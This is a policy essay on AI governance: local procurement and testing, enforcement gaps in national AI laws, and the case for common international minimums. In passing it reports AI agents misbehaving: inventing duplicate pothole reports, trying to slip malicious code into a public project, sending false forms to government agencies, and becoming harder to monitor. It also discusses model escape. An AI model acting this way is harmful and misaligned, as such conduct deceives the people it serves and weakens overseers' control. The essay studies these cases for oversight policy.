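The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed in 2025 that Congress pay for some of the missing skills. The proposal is modeled on the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program of 2021, which has given states almost $1 billion for basic protections and joint planning. The AI version would start with $55 million over three years, with up to $5 million for each of ten statewide projects and the rest for administration. States would have to report which risks they found, which they chose to reduce and how, and what happened once the system was in use. They would also publish their tools and meet twice a year to compare results.

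At $200,000 a year for a specialist, including overheads, $5 million would pay for only about eight people for three years, with nothing left for the project itself. That is too few to give every town an expert in a state with hundreds of towns, but eight people could test the products that many of those towns buy. A programme for all 50 states would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which the proposal considers too expensive, so it covers ten states and relies on the other 40 to copy what works.

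The proposal isn't yet an alignment programme, because its projects would deal with cybersecurity, energy use or data privacy. For example, a city would protect an AI dispatcher for emergency calls against hackers. The same team could also test whether the dispatcher closes calls without sending anyone, even when no hacker is involved. This would add little to the cost because the staff and the test system would already be there, so there is no good reason to wait until after a successful pilot, when the proposal leaves room for further risks.

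### City rules in China and Europe

Shanghai and Shenzhen can legislate on AI in ways that few cities elsewhere can. Shanghai ranks as a province, and Shenzhen's status as a special economic zone lets it depart from some national rules. Both brought AI regulations into force in late 2022, mainly to promote their industries. Shanghai's regulation also provides for a list of high-risk products that must pass a compliance review, and one of the review's principles is that people can control the product. Shenzhen's allows trials of low-risk products that no national or local standard covers yet, if the products meet advanced international standards.

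These regulations can serve as trials for national law, and China's plan to speed up AI legislation gives its drafters a reason to study them. But a city that wants to attract AI companies has an incentive to call a lenient trial a success, and a product approved in Shanghai may harm people in other provinces. To judge safety, the national government would need to know which products failed the review and what went wrong with those that passed, since the number of new companies is very little evidence of it.

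European cities have concentrated on openness. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers, where residents can look up what a system is for, what data it uses and how people supervise it. Cities had a largely consultative role in making the EU's AI Act, according to Klaus and Polsky, and they do not enforce it. They may still gain more from the Act than from their registers, because suppliers of high-risk systems will have to build in logging and ways for people to intervene once the Act's duties for those systems apply. American cities have to negotiate for these features. A European city that uses a high-risk system will also have duties, such as keeping the logs it controls for at least six months. A pothole agent would probably not count as high-risk, so European cities still need good contracts for everyday systems.

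Only some of these local measures would become unnecessary if every AI system were aligned, which is the test for alignment policy.

| Measure | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Contract terms on unintended actions | Alignment |
| Shanghai's review for control | Partly alignment |
| Shenzhen's product trials | Industry and adoption |
| San José's ban on emotion analysis | Ethics |
| Long Beach's product bans | Transparency, privacy and security |
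| Amsterdam's and Helsinki's registers, San José's inventory | Public transparency |

A register tells residents which decisions involve an algorithm. They would want to know this even if every algorithm worked perfectly, so a register is not alignment policy. It is also a poor way to find misaligned systems, because officials write each entry to describe what a system is supposed to do, and a misaligned system does something else. For example, the pothole agent's entry could still have been accurate when the agent began to invent duplicates.

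Still, a city could make its register more useful for alignment with little extra work by adding the actions each system may take without approval, the date and result of its last test, and any incidents since then. Another city considering buying the same pothole agent could then read about the duplicates before signing a contract.

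## Laws that outrun the capacity to enforce them

National governments, like cities, can give themselves powers that nobody on their staff is able to use. The implementation gap is the distance between what a law or strategy promises and what the state can carry out. One way to measure it is to ask how far a country has got through five stages:

1. The government adopts a text.
2. It names a body to apply the text.
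3. The body gets staff and a budget.
4. The body carries out its first inspection.
5. The body imposes its first sanction.

The first two stages cost little, but the third requires funding every year. The fifth is harder to interpret, because a regulator that has never fined anyone may have found no punishable violations.

| | Text | Body | Staff and money | Inspections and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
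| Bangladesh | Draft policy (July 2026) | Seven proposed | Perhaps a dozen officials for one of them | Not yet possible |
| Ghana | Strategy, approved in February 2026 | Office did not exist in April 2026 | None for the office | Not yet possible |
| Rwanda | Policy, approved in April 2023 | Office had not opened by April 2026 | $1.2 million of $76.5 million raised by 2023 | Not yet possible for the office |
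| Indonesia | Strategy, launched in 2020 | Ethics council did not exist in April 2026 | None for the council | Not yet possible |
| EU, frontier models | Law | AI Office | 36 people in the evaluation unit (July 2026) | Requests for information, no fines |
| EU, other AI systems | Law | Complete in 9 of 27 countries (June 2026) | Varies by country | Main duties start in December 2027 |

### Four plans still waiting for their offices

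Bangladesh has the most elaborate plan. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) describes a policy with seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with some of the powers of a court. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect one of the seven bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning.

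BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026) reported in July that the technology minister said the country was still working on the policy, though some accounts treat it as finished. In the same month, experts quoted in Naya Diganta's *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি* saw a severe shortage of the institutions and trained people needed to carry it out. Because the policy is unfinished, the government still has time to simplify the plan. Seven bodies of a dozen people each would employ 84, more than twice as many as the EU unit that evaluates frontier models. But splitting 84 generalists among seven offices would make it hard for any of them to learn the work.

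Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026. Kimumwe, of the African digital policy group CIPESA, dates the strategy a year earlier, which would make the wait more than three years. The Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy still did not exist in April 2026.

Rwanda planned an office of the same name. Its policy would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years, or $15.3 million a year, so the $1.2 million it had raised by 2023 would last about four weeks. Rwanda approved the policy that same year, so the figure shows a slow start but is weak evidence of the money available today. The office's absence three years later is better evidence of an enforcement gap. Rwanda also gave part of the work to its existing utilities regulator and cyber security authority. They can begin without the office, though Kimumwe warns that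 divided mandates often lead to conflict and delay. Rwanda's high governance score in the Oxford index evidently reflects its policy documents more than its enforcement.

Indonesia's AI strategy, which runs to 2045, calls for an AI ethics council, but the government had not set one up by April 2026. Meanwhile, the government introduced facial recognition for law enforcement without any legal framework.

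None of these four texts is a binding AI law, although the title of Chowdhury and Das's article suggests otherwise. A government that doesn't open an office planned in its strategy breaks a political promise, but no company escapes a legal duty. The gap would become more serious if these governments turned their plans into statutes without first finding staff to enforce them.

A government can work out what a strategy will cost and still not fund it. Kenya estimated that its 2025–2030 strategy would cost KSh 152 billion, or about 30 billion a year. Kimumwe found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget, which gives the whole technology sector 8.6 billion. Even that full amount would cover little more than a quarter of the strategy's yearly cost. The money mainly goes to broadband, digital skills and putting government services online, which a country with few specialists could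 reasonably fund first.

### Europe's missing authorities

The EU has far more money and regulatory experience, but most of its members missed the deadline for naming their AI enforcers. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify them. Chowdhury and Das say that eight of the 27 had formally named their enforcers.

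The figure of eight is probably too high. The Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both authorities by 17 June 2026, but three of them, Italy, Slovenia and Finland, did so under laws that took effect after the deadline. At most six can have finished on time, unless the eight include countries that had named only one authority. By June, another 12 countries had partly met the requirement and six had named neither authority. Estonia was among those that had named neither, although it has the world's highest score for public sector adoption in the Oxford index.

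Countries look much better under looser definitions. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) lists 72 enforcement bodies across 30 European countries and treats only about two countries as undecided. CMS reaches the figure in its title, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by counting existing inspectors of toys, lifts and other products, who also become AI inspectors when those products contain AI. Greece's recycling agency is one of them. A country can reach the second stage by adding AI to the duties of an office that has never examined an AI system.

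The missing national authorities matter little for frontier models, which the Commission's AI Office supervises centrally. The Office's unit for evaluating these models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about three for each of the roughly dozen suppliers above the Act's computing threshold. On 1 September the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

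It later wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for more details of their incidents and what they had changed since. These letters begin the fourth stage, but each company still decides how to word its answer. An inspector who tested the model would not have to rely on the company's account.

The EU has also given companies more time. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that rules on certain high-risk systems will now start in December 2027, and rules on those built into regulated products in August 2028. The technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were also late. Postponement narrows the implementation gap by reducing what the law requires for now. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that attributes the Act's slow progress to fears about competitiveness as well as shortages of staff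 and money, so more inspectors alone would not have kept it on schedule.

### What auditors and indices found

National audit offices can examine a government from the inside. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) combines findings from 12 of them, including those of Albania, France, Israel and Switzerland. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the offices worked through more than 92 questions on nine topics they had chosen by vote. Some answers were a yes or no, others were figures or descriptions, and the auditors grouped the descriptions under common terms to compare them. Not every office got an answer to every question.

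All 12 countries reported having a body that oversees AI. Only about half had published guidelines, fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget, and all of them lacked enough AI experts. Most of these governments had evidently reached the second stage and were struggling with the third.

Even the second stage may be less secure than the answers suggest. Eight of the 12 countries are in the EU, but the Future of Life Institute lists only two of them, Italy and Lithuania, as having named both authorities by June 2026. In the audit, a body can apparently count as responsible for oversight even if it has no power to enforce the AI Act.

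Evidence on the gap between rich and poor countries is less solid than it looks. Chowdhury and Das cite the AGILE Index as showing that middle-income countries trail rich ones by over 40 percentage points in their capacity to carry out regulation. The index's main averages show nothing so large:

| AGILE pillar | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 48 | 24 |
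| Conditions for governance | 71 | 72 |
| Policy instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Effectiveness of governance | 43 | 46 |

None of the index's four pillars measures enforcement directly, although one of its 17 narrower dimensions might have a gap of 40 points. The instruments pillar mostly records what governments have adopted, such as strategies, laws and standards, and countries' scores on it range from 10.7 to 99.9. Zeng and colleagues found that all 40 countries in the index had a national AI strategy, but only 26 had passed or were drafting a general AI law.

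The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer, because its researchers looked for signs that governments were acting on their commitments. Its best-known result is that 78% of "framework cases" in the Global South are non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. A case is one topic that a country's rules or plans cover, so a strategy that deals with eight topics can produce eight cases. The percentages therefore don't give the share of laws or documents that are binding. Combined with the average number of topics each country covers, they give a rough idea of how much binding law there is:

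Global South: 4.7 topics × 22% binding ≈ 1 binding topic per country

Global North: 11.1 topics × 58% binding ≈ 6 binding topics per country

This large difference in legal protection does not measure the implementation gap, because a government that issues only voluntary guidelines commits to little and can fall only a little short. The index's figures on implementation are more relevant. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% of those in the Global South. This ten-point difference is much smaller than the headline figures might suggest, and nearly half of cases worldwide had no evidence of implementation.

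Implementation also varies by subject. In African data up to September 2025, researchers found implementation of about 66% of frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Training courses are easier to start than oversight offices and meet less opposition.

### Why governments copy laws they cannot apply

Foreign advisers may be one cause of the gap between AI laws and the capacity to enforce them. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh all worked with GIZ, Germany's development agency, and with UNESCO, which could explain why their plans share so much vocabulary and why two of them include an office of the same name. But contact with an adviser does not prove that the adviser wrote the plan, and many governments would have read the EU's law without help. To show that donors caused the gap, researchers would need to compare these countries with similar ones that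 drafted alone. Donors may have more influence over the timing, since a drafting project ends when the document is ready, while a regulator has to pay salaries for decades.

The evidence of company influence is more specific. According to Chowdhury and Das, Google committed $2.1 million to the development of Nigeria's 2025 strategy, and a Google report that recommended a "cloud-first" policy guided the text. Google sells cloud services, so it had a clear conflict of interest. This explains why a strategy might favour a supplier, but not why a government would copy strict rules, since a cloud company has little reason to recommend seven regulators. If companies contribute to the implementation gap, they more likely do so by encouraging governments to buy AI before anyone can check it.

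Reputation fits the general pattern best, though it is the hardest motive to prove. A government gets attention when it publishes a strategy, but few foreigners notice whether it later hires inspectors. Indices that give points for documents add to the reward. In October 2026 the United Nations adopted a Bangladesh-led resolution on AI, according to a Bangla-language report by bdnews24 (2026), less than three months after the minister said the country's own policy was unfinished. This is only weak evidence that Bangladesh wanted the prestige, because diplomats can move faster than regulators without being insincere.

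Chowdhury and Das call the enforcement gap structural rather than a matter of political will, while Kimumwe thinks missing budgets often show a lack of will. Both could be right about different stages. Bangladesh can't train machine-learning specialists by decree, but a shortage of engineers doesn't explain why a cabinet takes over two years to approve a strategy.

### Should capacity come before law?

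These failures suggest that poorer countries should build capacity before they legislate. Waiting would save officials from administering duties they don't understand and avoid telling citizens and investors that protection exists when it does not. Chowdhury and Das worry about this false reassurance.

One counterargument is that a law can push a government to build the capacity to enforce it. Auditors in the 12-country study called the EU AI Act a "powerful catalyst". Poland's bill to apply the Act would set up a new Commission on Development and Safety of AI, and Ireland planned a National AI Office. Without a legal deadline, a finance ministry could have refused to fund either body for years.

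But the EU can press its members to build enforcement capacity, whereas no outside body can do the same to Bangladesh or most other countries. The Act requires members to give their authorities adequate money and staff, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may start infringement proceedings against a country that names no authority.

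African privacy law is a better guide to what happens without that pressure. Kimumwe counts 40 African countries with data protection laws and identifies unclear funding for regulators as one of the main obstacles to applying the laws. Unlike the AI strategies, these are statutes, yet many did not produce a well-funded regulator. A parliament that wants its law to create capacity should write the funding into it, perhaps through a fee on suppliers, rather than rely on later budgets.

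The other reply is that AI misuse does harm before a country has set up an AI office, and a law may do some good in the meantime. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of 135 countries. Indonesia did not need a specialist regulator to decide when police may scan faces. If a law bans scans without a warrant, a court can apply the ban and a journalist can report that police have broken it.

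This works less well for people who can't get to court. Chowdhury and Das note that rural women, informal workers and speakers of languages that AI systems handle badly are among the most exposed to ungoverned AI and the least likely to use formal protections. They need an official who acts without waiting for a complaint.

Chowdhury and Das want four foundations in place before anything else: a regulator with real authority, government databases that can exchange information, trained civil servants, and a focus on two or three sectors. In most countries it takes a law to give a regulator authority, so governments there cannot follow a strict version of "capacity first". Chowdhury and Das do not advise governments to wait, and their proposal is better understood as a case for a shorter law.

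The evidence supports passing such a law early but phasing in its duties. A government could immediately apply the rules that existing judges and officials understand, then set up and fund the regulator, and add technical duties once the regulator has staff to check compliance. The EU did something similar for frontier models, giving developers duties a year before the Commission could enforce them. The value of that year depended on how many people the Commission hired, and a unit of 36 suggests that it should have hired more.

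### What alignment duties demand of a regulator

Officials can check compliance with many AI rules by reading. For example, they can see whether a chatbot tells users that it is a machine, or whether a company has filed its impact assessment. Compliance with alignment duties is harder to check because these duties concern how a model will behave when it isn't being monitored, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence.

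| Duty | What a regulator needs to check it | Could a dozen generalists do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Someone to read it | Yes, though they could not judge its quality |
| Report incidents on time | A contact point, and access to logs to find unreported cases | Only for incidents the company admits |
| Test for unintended behaviour before release | Model access, computing power and evaluation specialists | No |
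| Correct a fault after it comes to light | The same, to repeat the test | No |

A regulator that can do only the first task and part of the second will tend to reward good paperwork. Even the EU has this problem. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) summarises an open letter in which the Future Society and other groups argue that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

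Legal powers can't replace that capacity. The Act lets market surveillance authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances, but CMS doubts that most of these authorities could interpret it. Even an expert would find the code of limited use for judging alignment, because a model's behaviour comes from its training. To learn whether the model would evade a restriction, for example, the regulator would have to run it many times and study what it did.

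Testing frontier models is expensive for any country. Britain's AI Security Institute spends £66 million (about $88 million) a year, more than Rwanda's entire AI policy would cost over five years. Rwanda's plan is mainly about health care, farming and rural services, and diverting the money to frontier model testing would be a strange decision. If Rwanda passed a law requiring such tests, its officials would have to accept results from the developer or another government.

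Enforcement may also require more resources over time, even if the law stays the same. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a regulator with enough staff to check this year's models will need more people or better tools to enforce the same duty for next year's models.

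## The arguments for and against one policy for every country

A government that copies another country's law and cannot enforce it would probably have done better to write its own. But a misaligned model can harm people far from the country that trained it, which is a reason for governments to act alike. Both sides argue about "one size fits all" policy, a phrase that covers three separate claims.

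### Aims, duties and institutions

- The same aims: every government wants AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, and wants to limit the harm when they don't.
- The same duties: every country's law demands the same things, such as an incident report within 72 hours.
- The same institutions: every country has the same kinds of public body, such as a testing institute or an AI regulator.

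A country can accept one of these claims and reject another. Britain and Germany both have testing institutes, but a law on frontier models applies only in Germany. Two countries could also impose the same reporting duty but require the reports to go to different offices.

The Cayman Islands, a British territory of 89,000 people, would accept the aims but not the institutions. Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work of the territory's digital strategy taskforce, argues in *When the framework doesn't fit* that a separate AI regulator would make no sense there. The islands hope to equip their financial services regulator and ombudsman to handle AI instead. "We are not asking for a lower standard," Deasey-Weinstein writes. This leaves open how far the islands' duties should differ from Europe's.

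Governments do agree on the aims in general terms. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers of advanced AI. The same governments disagree about how urgent these issues are. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

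That order makes sense for many of them, and a government can want aligned AI while spending its money on something else. Chowdhury and Das report that internet penetration in Rwanda rose from 26% in 2020 to 62% in 2024, which may well have done more for Rwandans than an alignment programme would have.

Most disputes are therefore about duties and institutions. The American debate over preemption is a similar dispute within one country. Hardly anyone in it defends unsafe models, and the disagreement is over whether the federal government or the states should write the rules.

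### The case for different policies

The argument against uniformity has four premises.

1. Countries face different risks from AI.
2. They have different capacities to deal with those risks.
3. Their legal systems and values differ.
4. Nobody knows yet which rules work, so the world will learn more from several than from one.

The premise about risk is not obviously true, because a country with no frontier developers, and so no training runs to supervise, may still suffer when a model misbehaves. Deasey-Weinstein says that the Cayman Islands face every AI risk that larger places do, because their financial firms process globally important transactions and their residents use the same platforms as people in London or New York. Countries differ more in which faults they can fix than in which faults can hurt them. A law on how developers train models would achieve nothing in the Cayman Islands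 until a developer moved there, while a rule on what banks must check before they let an AI agent move money could help at once. This is a good argument for different legal duties in different countries, even where their exposure is the same.

Countries differ greatly in their capacity to implement and enforce AI policy. By Deasey-Weinstein's figures, the EU allocated roughly €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act and still fell behind. That is about €2.20 for each of its 450 million people. The same amount per person would give the Cayman Islands just under €200,000, perhaps enough for one or two specialists.

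But low capacity justifies lacking a laboratory much more than it justifies lacking rules. TechCabal's *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* criticises African governments and firms that adopt European or American frameworks wholesale, because these appear safe enough to satisfy foreign partners but protect nobody locally. It equally criticises deploying AI with no formal framework and relying on founders' good intentions. A small country that rejects the EU's rules as too heavy still has to choose other rules.

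The third premise, about law and values, has solid evidence. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares delegations' statements at the UN dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye's and Japan's statements did not mention human rights either, so the division is not simply between democracies and other states. Copying international frameworks makes the mismatch worse. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, finds that countries too often treat these frameworks as templates rather than references because little else is available.

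Differences in national values are less of a problem for alignment than for most AI policy. No government's published values support letting an agent falsify its own logs. The differences matter more when a state wants models to withhold information that users want, because countries then disagree about what it means for a model to behave as intended.

Different legal systems can also impose the same duty. China could do so through an agency's rules and Britain through its existing regulators. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025), in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, a United Nations University report on Britain, China, Singapore and South Korea, call this kind of coordination between laws a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. They warn that shared words can mislead, since "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. Countries that signed a treaty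 requiring "human oversight" might agree on the phrase but not on what it means.

The case for letting countries experiment with different policies depends on the kind of harm. If Singapore and Brazil regulate hospital chatbots differently, their hospitals bear most of the consequences and other countries can learn from the results. If one country experiments with lax security for frontier models, a failure could harm people everywhere who never agreed to take part. Experiments also need a way to measure outcomes, and incident counts would be a bad measure because countries that report honestly would look worse.

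Deasey-Weinstein proposes small states as testing grounds because they can get every relevant decision-maker into one room and try out an approach within months. That is an advantage for testing rules about using AI, but regulators could learn little about how to supervise OpenAI from a trial in a territory without frontier developers.

### One authority or a network of bodies

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brookings Institution, makes the best-known argument against a single institution. It responds to proposals from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, among others, for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The paper calls such consolidation "premature". It argues that no government or organisation has the capacity to do everything, and that bureaucracy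 and tension between the great powers would slow a central body down. A network of overlapping bodies can carry on when one fails. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many others had already come to expect overlapping institutions.

Their best example, which no central authority planned, starts with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process on generative AI. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and these became the basis for a G7 code of conduct later that year. The OECD then developed a system for companies to report how they apply the code, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group that supports it.

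Everything in the chain is voluntary, though, so the chain shows that a network can spread a text quickly, which is easier than getting a developer to change a model. Nobody was required to keep the process going, either. According to Tanner and colleagues, when the G7's leaders met in France in June 2026 with AI executives present, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

Kerry and colleagues also cite the internet as a precedent because it runs without a central governing body. They acknowledge that this precedent is weak because engineers had to add security and privacy afterwards. Doing so worked tolerably well for websites, but it would not work for a dangerous model whose weights thieves had already copied.

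Kerry and colleagues oppose a single institution, but they concede that divergent national rules can "enable a race to the bottom" and that companies can exploit the differences. They therefore favour more similar duties and want governments to reduce needless divergence. A follow-up from Brookings, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, argues that governance can stay coherent if its instruments connect, even if they never converge. For instance, it links the Hiroshima reporting framework to the EU's transparency duties. If one report served both purposes, companies would save work and regulators could compare what they received.

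Some of the organisations behind these arguments take money from AI companies. Brookings lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its unrestricted donors and says they do not influence its findings. The Chinese AI company SenseTime funded the United Nations University report. Large companies have an interest in compatible rules and perhaps in having no strong global regulator, but the case for a network doesn't depend on trusting its funders. A world authority would need the consent of the United States. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

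### The case for a common minimum

A common minimum is a set of duties that every country would apply, though each could go further. It requires much less of countries than identical laws would. The argument for it also has four premises.

1. Harm from a misaligned model crosses borders.
2. Firms can move to the country with the weakest rules.
3. Every country could meet a small set of duties.
4. Shared rules cost less to follow and to enforce.

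AI can cause harm across borders. In one of Britain's tests, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project that people anywhere might have used. This risk supports a minimum standard for countries that host the computing power for frontier training far better than it supports one for every country, because the rule has to bind whoever can prevent the harm. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If every country except these two adopted the standard, it would miss about 90% of that computing power.

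Whether every country could meet a small set of duties depends on which duties it includes. Even the Cayman Islands could name one official to receive warnings about AI incidents and pass them on. Critics will reply that any duty 190 governments can all meet is bound to be trivial. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes this tension in the UN dialogue, where universal membership provides legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond "the lowest common denominator".

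A list of contacts matters because agencies dealing with the same problem may not know to share information. The State Department and the Philadelphia police had no reason to do so while Anthropic's test models were sending them false forms, and two agencies on different continents would have even less reason. The minimum would also need authors from more countries than usual. Deasey-Weinstein cites a UN report that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took no part in any of seven major non-UN initiatives on AI governance.

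The saving from shared rules is easy to illustrate. If ten testing institutes wanted to accept one another's results and negotiated in pairs, they would need 45 agreements. For 195 countries the number would be:

195 × 194 / 2 = 18,915

With a common format, each country would need to join only once. But a mistake in a common rule affects every country that adopts it, and treaties are slow to amend. It is therefore safer to agree on how to report incidents than on which models are dangerous. For example, if a treaty had imposed safety duties only on models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations, DeepSeek's V3 would have been exempt, and no single country could have added it to the models covered.

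The remaining premise, that firms will move, is a claim about what companies do, and there is some evidence on it.

### Have companies moved or withheld products?

Uber's testing of self-driving cars is the clearest case of a company fleeing an AI rule. In December 2016 Uber began testing the cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Uber obtained Californian permits a few months later but kept testing in Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in March 2018. A laxer jurisdiction had competed for the business and one of its residents died, which is what supporters of a common minimum fear. Investigators found several causes, though, so nobody can be sure that she would have survived under California's rules.

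Uber moved its tests, which need only roads, but there is no comparable case of a frontier developer changing countries to escape safety rules. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then took this back within days. OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI also remain in San Francisco almost a year after California's SB 53 took effect. Their staying there is weaker evidence than it may seem, because SB 53 requires fairly little and a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply to sell to Californians.

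Companies have held back products much more often.

| Company | Product | Where and until when | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Italy, for four weeks until late April 2023 | Data protection |
| Google | Bard, a chatbot | EU, until July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta | Meta AI, an assistant | EU, until March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU, until spring 2025 | Competition |

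Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) points to data protection law, which was also behind most of these examples. The delays were temporary, and none resulted from a duty to test a model for misalignment or to report an incident. The EU could not enforce such duties on frontier developers until August 2026, so the absence of withdrawals so far is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a large fine.

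Withholding a product from a market may not exempt a company from that market's rules. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may still apply to models never released to the public. If that view prevails, a developer that used a model in a European office but didn't sell it in Europe would still have to comply with the Act, despite giving up the sales.

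Countries that import AI may have more to fear from the exporter's government than from their own regulation. In 2026, the American government put the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 on hold. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

The evidence therefore only modestly supports the fear that companies will relocate, and small countries have more reason to worry than large ones. A small country with unusual rules could lose access to a model altogether, as could a small American state such as Wyoming, so small countries have more to gain from duties that many countries share.

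### How countries' efforts combine

Uniformity matters a great deal for some alignment tasks and hardly at all for others. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained why in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, a 1983 article about public goods in general. He pointed out that sometimes only the largest contribution to a public good counts, and sometimes only the smallest, whereas economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Scott Barrett applied similar distinctions to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

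For three countries, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the effort each one makes and G the benefit that all three receive. The three cases are:

Best effort: G = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Sum of efforts: G = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

Weakest effort: G = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Suppose country A makes 10 units of effort, country B makes 4 and country C makes 1. The table compares the current benefit with the benefit if the three split the same total equally, and if a donor added three units to either A or C.

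| What decides the benefit | Now (10, 4, 1) | Equal shares (5, 5, 5) | Three more units in A (13, 4, 1) | Three more units in C (10, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort | 10 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Sum of efforts | 15 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Weakest effort | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Dividing the same total effort equally among countries would halve the benefit if it depends on the country with the best effort, multiply it by five if it depends on the country with the weakest, and leave it unchanged if it depends on the total.

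#### Research breakthroughs

Barrett's example of a best-effort problem is an asteroid on course for Earth, which one successful mission could deflect for everyone. A breakthrough in alignment research would be similar, because no other country would need to repeat it. Requiring every country to run the same research programme would spread money and specialists too thinly, so countries do better to back a few strong programmes, as long as those programmes publish their results.

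The formula leaves out the fact that nobody knows beforehand whose effort will turn out best. If three independent teams each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Funders should therefore support several teams with different ideas, though the teams need not be in different countries.

#### Incident reports and local tests

Barrett uses greenhouse gas emissions as an example of a sum, since a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted. Several alignment tasks are roughly sums too. Each incident report adds to what regulators know about how agents fail, and each test in another language covers a few more users. Countries can contribute very different amounts without making the total useless. The usual danger is that each country waits for the others to do the work.

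Countries can combine their reports of AI incidents only if they count the same things. If one country records every unauthorised login and another records only injuries, adding their totals tells us nothing useful. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried about this, and noted that New York and California have coordinated on how to define an AI incident. For this kind of task, countries need a common format but can differ on nearly everything else.

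#### Containing a dangerous model

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-effort case with a low, circular island where each citizen builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everyone, however high the other walls are. Smallpox eradication worked in much the same way. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and until then every other country had to keep protecting itself against the disease, so richer countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination in poorer ones.

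Containment has the same structure if several data centres hold copies of a dangerous model and thieves can target the least protected one. Better security in A would then be wasted as long as C's remained weak. This is the best argument for a uniform duty, and also for A to pay for C's security, since C may be unable to afford it. The citizens on the island have a strong motive to maintain their walls because each would be flooded too, but a country might be more careless if most of the likely victims lived elsewhere.

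The formula applies only to countries where somebody trains or stores such a model. A model can't escape from a country that doesn't have it, so the Cayman Islands' lack of a frontier security law doesn't make an escape more likely. The list of relevant countries is short for now, because two countries have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, but it will grow as training gets cheaper and companies build data centres abroad. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the model can no longer be contained and every country has to rely on its defences. Those defences also make the formula too pessimistic, because a country that has patched its servers will suffer less from an escaped model.

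### What states have agreed so far

International agreements have mostly settled aims, and some of the more recent ones have also created institutions. Very few have created duties.

| Agreement | Who joined | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Aims, including human control |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Aims, and a wish for compatible rules |
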